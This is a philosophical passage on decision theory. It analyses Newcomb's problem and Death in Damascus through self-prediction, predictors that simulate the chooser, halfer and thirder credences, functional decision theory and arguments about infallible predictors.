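This drawback is clearest for someone who knows what she usually does. Suppose the traveller has faced a milder version of Death ten times, with only her purse at stake, and went to Aleppo on eight of them. Before she starts deliberating, she has p = 0.8 and therefore q = 0.74. If she then drops p but keeps q and R, she can use the formula to recover p = 0.8. To have no probability for her own choice, she must also give up something she believes about the book, either q or R.

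Hájek thinks a deliberator usually has better evidence about her choice than onlookers do, because she knows her record and can notice her own inclinations. Rabinowicz asks why she should discard evidence that nothing has undermined. According to the abstract of *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the opposing view, which holds that a deliberator cannot rationally accommodate evidence about what she is likely to do. The abstract says he also overlooks the best argument for it.

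Joyce holds that the traveller can ignore such evidence because her decision will settle what she does. This is a good reason for her not to treat her record as fixing her choice, but it does not apply to the book, because Death made the entry weeks ago and may have relied on the same ten trips. Deciding to stay cannot change the entry, so she is not similarly free to believe what she likes about it. In his 2012 article on instability, Joyce himself requires her to choose using beliefs that reflect all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

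How much her record should count depends on how Death uses it. If he looked only at her past trips, her present inclination to stay gives her no new evidence about the book. Her q remains 0.74, she should stay, and the 0.9 figure does not apply to her. But if he can foresee that she will depart from her habit, an inclination to stay lowers q, and she faces the unstable problem again. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states. Whether her inclination does so here depends on Death's method, and she cannot discover that method by refusing to predict herself.

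Her habits can also matter because she may be deciding now on something she will have to carry out later. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) examines several arguments against using self-prediction in practical reasoning and finds that they do not support a blanket ban, though it holds that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still has some importance of its own. A traveller who knows that she loses her nerve on the road can therefore allow for this when she plans the journey, without treating it as a reason to lose her nerve.

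## A predictor that simulates the chooser, and perfect accuracy

A chooser's habits matter only if the Predictor used them, and we cannot tell from an accuracy figure such as 0.9 whether it did. We can instead describe the Predictor's method and then work out its accuracy, as Cooper and colleagues do for their 75 per cent Predictor.

The Predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the Predictor puts the million in the opaque box with probability 0.5. If it lands tails, the Predictor simulates the chooser facing the same two boxes, and puts the million in only if the simulated chooser takes one box. Someone who is sure to take one box then has a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 chance of finding the million, while someone who is sure to take both has a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 chance.

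If the simulation is good enough, the simulated chooser has the same thoughts as the real one, so someone facing the boxes cannot tell which she is. Applying CDT then also requires her credence, s, that she is the simulation.

### The chance of being the simulation

Choosing a value for s is like solving the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot tell the wakings apart. Philosophers have two main rules for such cases.

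| Where the chooser might be | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she is the real chooser | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and she is the real chooser | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and she is the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A halfer reasons that she would face the boxes at least once however the coin landed, so facing them gives her no evidence about the coin. She keeps a credence of 1/2 in tails and divides it equally between the two choosers there would be if it landed tails. A thirder gives each situation a credence proportional to the number of choosers she expects to be in it. That number is 1/2 for each of the three situations, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

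If she is the real chooser, taking one box loses her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the Predictor to put in the million, which the real chooser will collect. Assuming that she wants the real chooser to have the money,

U(A1) − U(A2) = s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

This is $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder. CDT recommends one-boxing whenever s is above 1/1001. The formula does not include the act credence p, so one-boxing is better whatever she expects to do, and p = 1 is now the only self-consistent credence.

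A Predictor of this kind can have any accuracy R from 0.5 to 1 by running the simulation with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise filling the box at random. A halfer's s is then R − 1/2, and a thirder's is (2R − 1)/(2R).

| R | Chance of a simulation | CDT's advantage for one box, halfing | CDT's advantage for one box, thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | 0.001 | −$499.50 | $0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | $249,250 | $332,667 |
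| 0.9 | 0.8 | $399,400 | $443,889 |
| 1 | 1 | $499,500 | $499,500 |

A thirder who follows CDT switches to one-boxing at R = 0.5005, the same point as an evidentialist. The expected number of choosers, real and simulated, is 2R. Multiplying the thirder's expected gain from one-boxing by 2R gives 2,000,000R − 1,001,000, which is EDT's value for one-boxing minus its value for two-boxing. At R = 0.75, 1.5 × $332,667 is about $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

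The Predictor's accuracy still doesn't settle what CDT recommends. A Predictor that asks only what the chooser has studied may have the same R, but it doesn't simulate her, so her s is 0 and CDT recommends both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with the prediction even when nobody simulates her, because anything that is sure to act as she does has the same claim to be her. This is plausible for a detailed model of her reasoning, but much less so for a prediction based only on what she studied.

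### What simulations can reproduce

A Predictor's dependence function, F(p), gives the chance that it forecasts one-boxing when the chooser takes one box with probability p. For the 75 per cent Predictor, this function is a straight line. Cooper and colleagues ask which other functions a Predictor could produce by running simulations of the chooser, each of which independently takes one box with the same probability p.

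Suppose the predictor runs N simulations and has a rule that gives the chance of a one-box forecast for each possible list of results. The probability of any list is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s, so F(p) must be a polynomial. With two acts, some choice of N and rule produces a given polynomial if and only if the polynomial stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The only exceptions are the constant functions 0 and 1, which need no simulation. The curved function from Dorothea's dilemma, 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, meets this condition. Theodora would follow this function if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6.

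The function 4p(1 − p) fails the test because it equals 1 at p = 1/2. A Predictor with this function is certain to forecast two boxes for someone who always takes both, so it must forecast two boxes whenever every simulation takes both. At p = 1/2, there is always some chance that every simulation will take both, so the Predictor cannot be certain to forecast one box.

The predictor can get close, however, by running many simulations, finding the proportion that take one box, and applying the function to that proportion. At p = 1/2, its chance of predicting one box is 0.9 with ten simulations and 0.99 with a hundred. Cooper and colleagues prove that this method can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as one likes, and that the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the original one.

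If the function also has a definite slope at every p, the chooser can avoid the approximation. CDT compares small departures from what she expects to do, so her model of the simulations needs to match F(p) and its slope only at her own p. Cooper and colleagues also describe a rule that doesn't rely on simulations. For each thing that depends on her, the rule weights her credence that she is that thing by how strongly it responds to small changes in her odds. With either method, the policy she would have chosen in advance is always among those CDT permits.

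The approach can fail when the function jumps. Suppose the Predictor always forecasts the likelier act, and forecasts one box when p is exactly 1/2. The best policy is then p = 1/2. CDT permits this policy only if the two acts tie, so the chooser's credence in being the Predictor's model must exactly balance a possible gain of $1,000,000 against a possible loss of $1,000. If the visible prize were $2,000, p = 1/2 would still be best, but the same credence would no longer produce a tie, and that credence should not depend on the size of the prize. With a smooth function, the best p changes with the prizes, which preserves the tie.

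Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that, for at least one problem with a jump, CDT rejects the best policy on every theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions. Such a theory must have the chooser give some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. Their positive results also require the chooser and everything that depends on her to randomize separately.

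### Near-perfect accuracy

Neal argues that to be right 99.99 per cent of the time, a Predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain in detail, then simulate her thoughts and the room around her before she enters it. Sorting people into categories would not be enough, because a choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation.

Nobody can simulate a human chooser this way today. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a less exact one would be enough. Neal suspects that simulations of some people would often choose differently from the people themselves. A computer program would be easy to duplicate, but he sets that case aside because the standard problem is about human choosers.

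Neal also assumes functionalism, which implies that a detailed simulation of a person's thinking is conscious. If simulations were not conscious, the chooser could infer from her own consciousness that she was real, and he thinks she should then take both boxes. If they are conscious, she should assign a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation, and CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500. EDT favours one-boxing by $999,000 × R.

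R does not affect CDT's figure because Neal assumes that the simulated choice always determines what goes into the box. The Predictor errs only when the real chooser chooses differently from her simulation. If an assistant instead filled the box wrongly one time in ten, the simulated choice would change the probability of the million by 0.8 instead of 1, and the advantage CDT calculates for taking one box would fall to $399,500.

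The argument also requires the simulated chooser to care about the real one. If she didn't, she would choose as though she were certainly real, and EDT and CDT would disagree as usual. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who shares the real chooser's thoughts and can never be sure she is not the real one.

Many people find one-boxing most attractive when R is close to 1, and its defenders treat this as support for EDT. Neal answers that if such accuracy requires simulation, CDT also recommends one box, so the intuition doesn't favour either theory. This may show that the intuition is correct, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why people have it, since few of them have wondered whether they are simulations. Lewis suggested in 1979 that the ideal way to predict him would be to build a replica and watch what it did, but Neal notes that Lewis didn't consider that he might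 be the replica.

### Several simulations

A Predictor with imperfect simulations might run three of them and forecast whatever most of them do. Neal supposes that the real chooser and each simulation take one box with the same probability p, independently of one another. The chooser's credence that she is one of the simulations is 3/4. If she is, her choice affects the forecast only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So

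U(A1) − U(A2) = (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000

At p = 1 this is −$250. The other simulations are already certain to secure the million, so she might as well take both boxes in case she is the real chooser. The two acts have equal expected value when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, which gives p ≈ 0.99983. Her expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if she always took one box. Neal thinks this small gain is enough to refute the idea that she and her simulations are one person who must always make the same choice.

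The equation has another solution, at p ≈ 0.00017, and p = 0 is also self-consistent. If she is certain that the simulations will all take both boxes, her single choice cannot change the majority, so CDT tells her to take both and she wins $1,000. A chooser who starts undecided and revises her credence as Skyrms describes would avoid this outcome, because one-boxing looks better at every p between the two solutions. But one who starts certain that she will take both boxes has no reason to change.

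Cooper and colleagues' results have the same limitation: they show that CDT permits the best policy, but don't show that it rules out worse ones. In the full version of Dorothea's dilemma, Theodora wakes twice, with no memory of the first waking, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. CDT permits Dorothea to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Of all possible policies, 0.88 is the best and 0.36 the worst.

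### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

One objection is that these cases are no longer Newcomb's problem. The standard chooser knows that the Predictor has already filled the boxes, but someone who might be a simulation does not. Neal's condition (j) requires the chooser to know how the game is set up, and he accepts that simulation could be seen as violating it. He concludes that if simulation does violate the condition, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy is impossible, but if we allow simulation anyway, one-boxing is correct.

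The objection succeeds against anyone who claims that simulation makes CDT recommend taking one box in the original problem, where the choice cannot affect whether the million is in the box. In the simulation case the choice might affect this, and CDT recommends taking one box for the same reason that it recommends committing to one box before the Predictor examines the chooser. The objection does not affect Neal's narrower claim that a realistic account of near-perfect prediction would change what the chooser knows about her position.

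### Perfect accuracy without a simulation

Now suppose the Predictor is certain to be right and the chooser knows that she is not a simulation. With R = 1, the straight-line equation gives q = p. The chooser gives zero probability to taking only the opaque box and finding it empty, and to taking both boxes and finding the million. CDT still uses both outcomes. At p = 0.5, it gives their payoffs, $0 and $1,001,000, a weight of 0.5 each, although she is certain that she will leave with either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

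Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, consider this a basic flaw in CDT. They imagine Carl, who follows CDT, walking away from a perfect Predictor with $1,000. Carl says that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing, so he is imagining a mistake by a Predictor he knows to be perfect. They argue that CDT's "what if" scenarios break too many of the connections between a person's act and the world.

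In their alternative, functional decision theory (FDT), the chooser treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines changes in everything that depends on it, including any accurate model of her in the Predictor's mind. They compare the chooser and the Predictor to two calculators working out the same sum on opposite sides of the world. If one displays 7336, so will the other, although neither affects the other.

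Under FDT, against a perfect Predictor, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. EDT gives the same figures, but the theories differ when nothing models the decision. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer does not model Susan's decision, so under FDT her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and she should smoke. In Death in Damascus with a perfect Death, the traveller will die in either city under FDT, so she should stay and save the cost of the journey.

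The Predictor's method therefore matters for FDT too. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the Predictor builds a representation of the chooser and forecasts from it. If Cassandra only asks what someone studies, her forecast does not seem to depend on the output of that person's decision function, so FDT would presumably recommend taking both boxes.

FDT also has difficulty with impossible suppositions. Logic determines a function's output for a given input, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They regard the gap as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

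### The causalist reply

A causalist can answer the criticism by distinguishing the probability of a mistake from the probabilities CDT uses. As Lewis insisted in 1981, CDT uses unconditional credences in dependency hypotheses. The two that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the million is there whatever the chooser does and that it is absent whatever she does. At p = 0.5 she gives each a credence of 0.5, and neither is impossible. She can accept that taking one box would win her nothing if the million is absent, while being certain that she will not take one box in that case.

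We often reason about a perfect correlation by imagining that it fails. Suppose a barometer has never been wrong, and someone asks whether moving its needle by hand would prevent a storm. It would not, but to reach that answer we have to imagine the barometer being wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, because the barometer does not model the hand that moves its needle. Their objection to CDT must therefore be that it breaks the wrong connection, and to support this they need an independent argument that a forecast depends on the decision in a way that matters for choice.

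They argue mainly that people who follow FDT end up richer. They concede that both theories involve reasoning about impossible situations. If both boxes are transparent and a follower of FDT can see the million, she still leaves the $1,000, because she imagines that if she took both, she would probably have seen an empty box. They say the difference is practical, since the follower of FDT gets the money while Carl complains that Predictors punish rationality. A causalist will give the same reply as in the case of the business-class passengers. Perfect accuracy makes the disagreement more vivid but doesn't give either side a new premise.

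*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* similarly argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible Predictor as a special case if "infallible" means only that the Predictor is certain to be right in fact. It attributes the temptation to do so to a known cognitive illusion. The formulas support the argument, since raising R from 0.9999 to 1 increases one-boxing's advantage under EDT by $200 and leaves two-boxing's advantage under CDT at $1,000.

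### Whether she could prove the Predictor wrong

"Infallible" can also mean that the Predictor is incapable of error, and then it is less clear that the chooser has a choice. Don Locke argued that she would have every reason to think she has no choice, because only the predicted act is possible by the time she chooses. George Schlesinger concluded that such a Predictor could not exist.

In *Infallible predictors* (1988), Jordan Howard Sobel argued that a chooser cannot be sure in advance that she is unable to falsify the prediction, whatever it is. She may be certain that she won't falsify it and still be able to. Suppose the Predictor has forecast that she will take two boxes. If she is able to take one box, and doing so would not change the forecast, then she is able to make the forecast wrong.

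A chooser who believes that she cannot falsify the prediction must therefore believe either that only the predicted act is open to her, which leaves her nothing to decide, or that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently. In the second case, CDT recommends one box if she believes her choice would have caused the difference. If she believes the forecast would have differed without her choice causing it, she has accepted something close to FDT. A causalist who wants to keep the standard problem at R = 1 should say that the chooser will not falsify the prediction, although she could.

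Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this "could" is as puzzling as anything in FDT. If the world is deterministic, a person can physically perform only one act, yet to apply CDT she has to imagine performing others. They argue that any principled objection to her controlling the output of her decision function also applies to her controlling her act. This fairly answers the charge that only FDT is committed to impossible control, but it does not show which kind of control should guide a choice.

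Sobel returned to such cases in a later book, which *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will* discusses. His choosers are sure, or nearly sure, that whatever they do has already been predicted, but they do not know which act was predicted until they perform it. He held that Newcomb's problem has a rational solution under these conditions, but that the Samarra problem, a relative of Death in Damascus, has none because the chooser could not ratify any choice on reflection.
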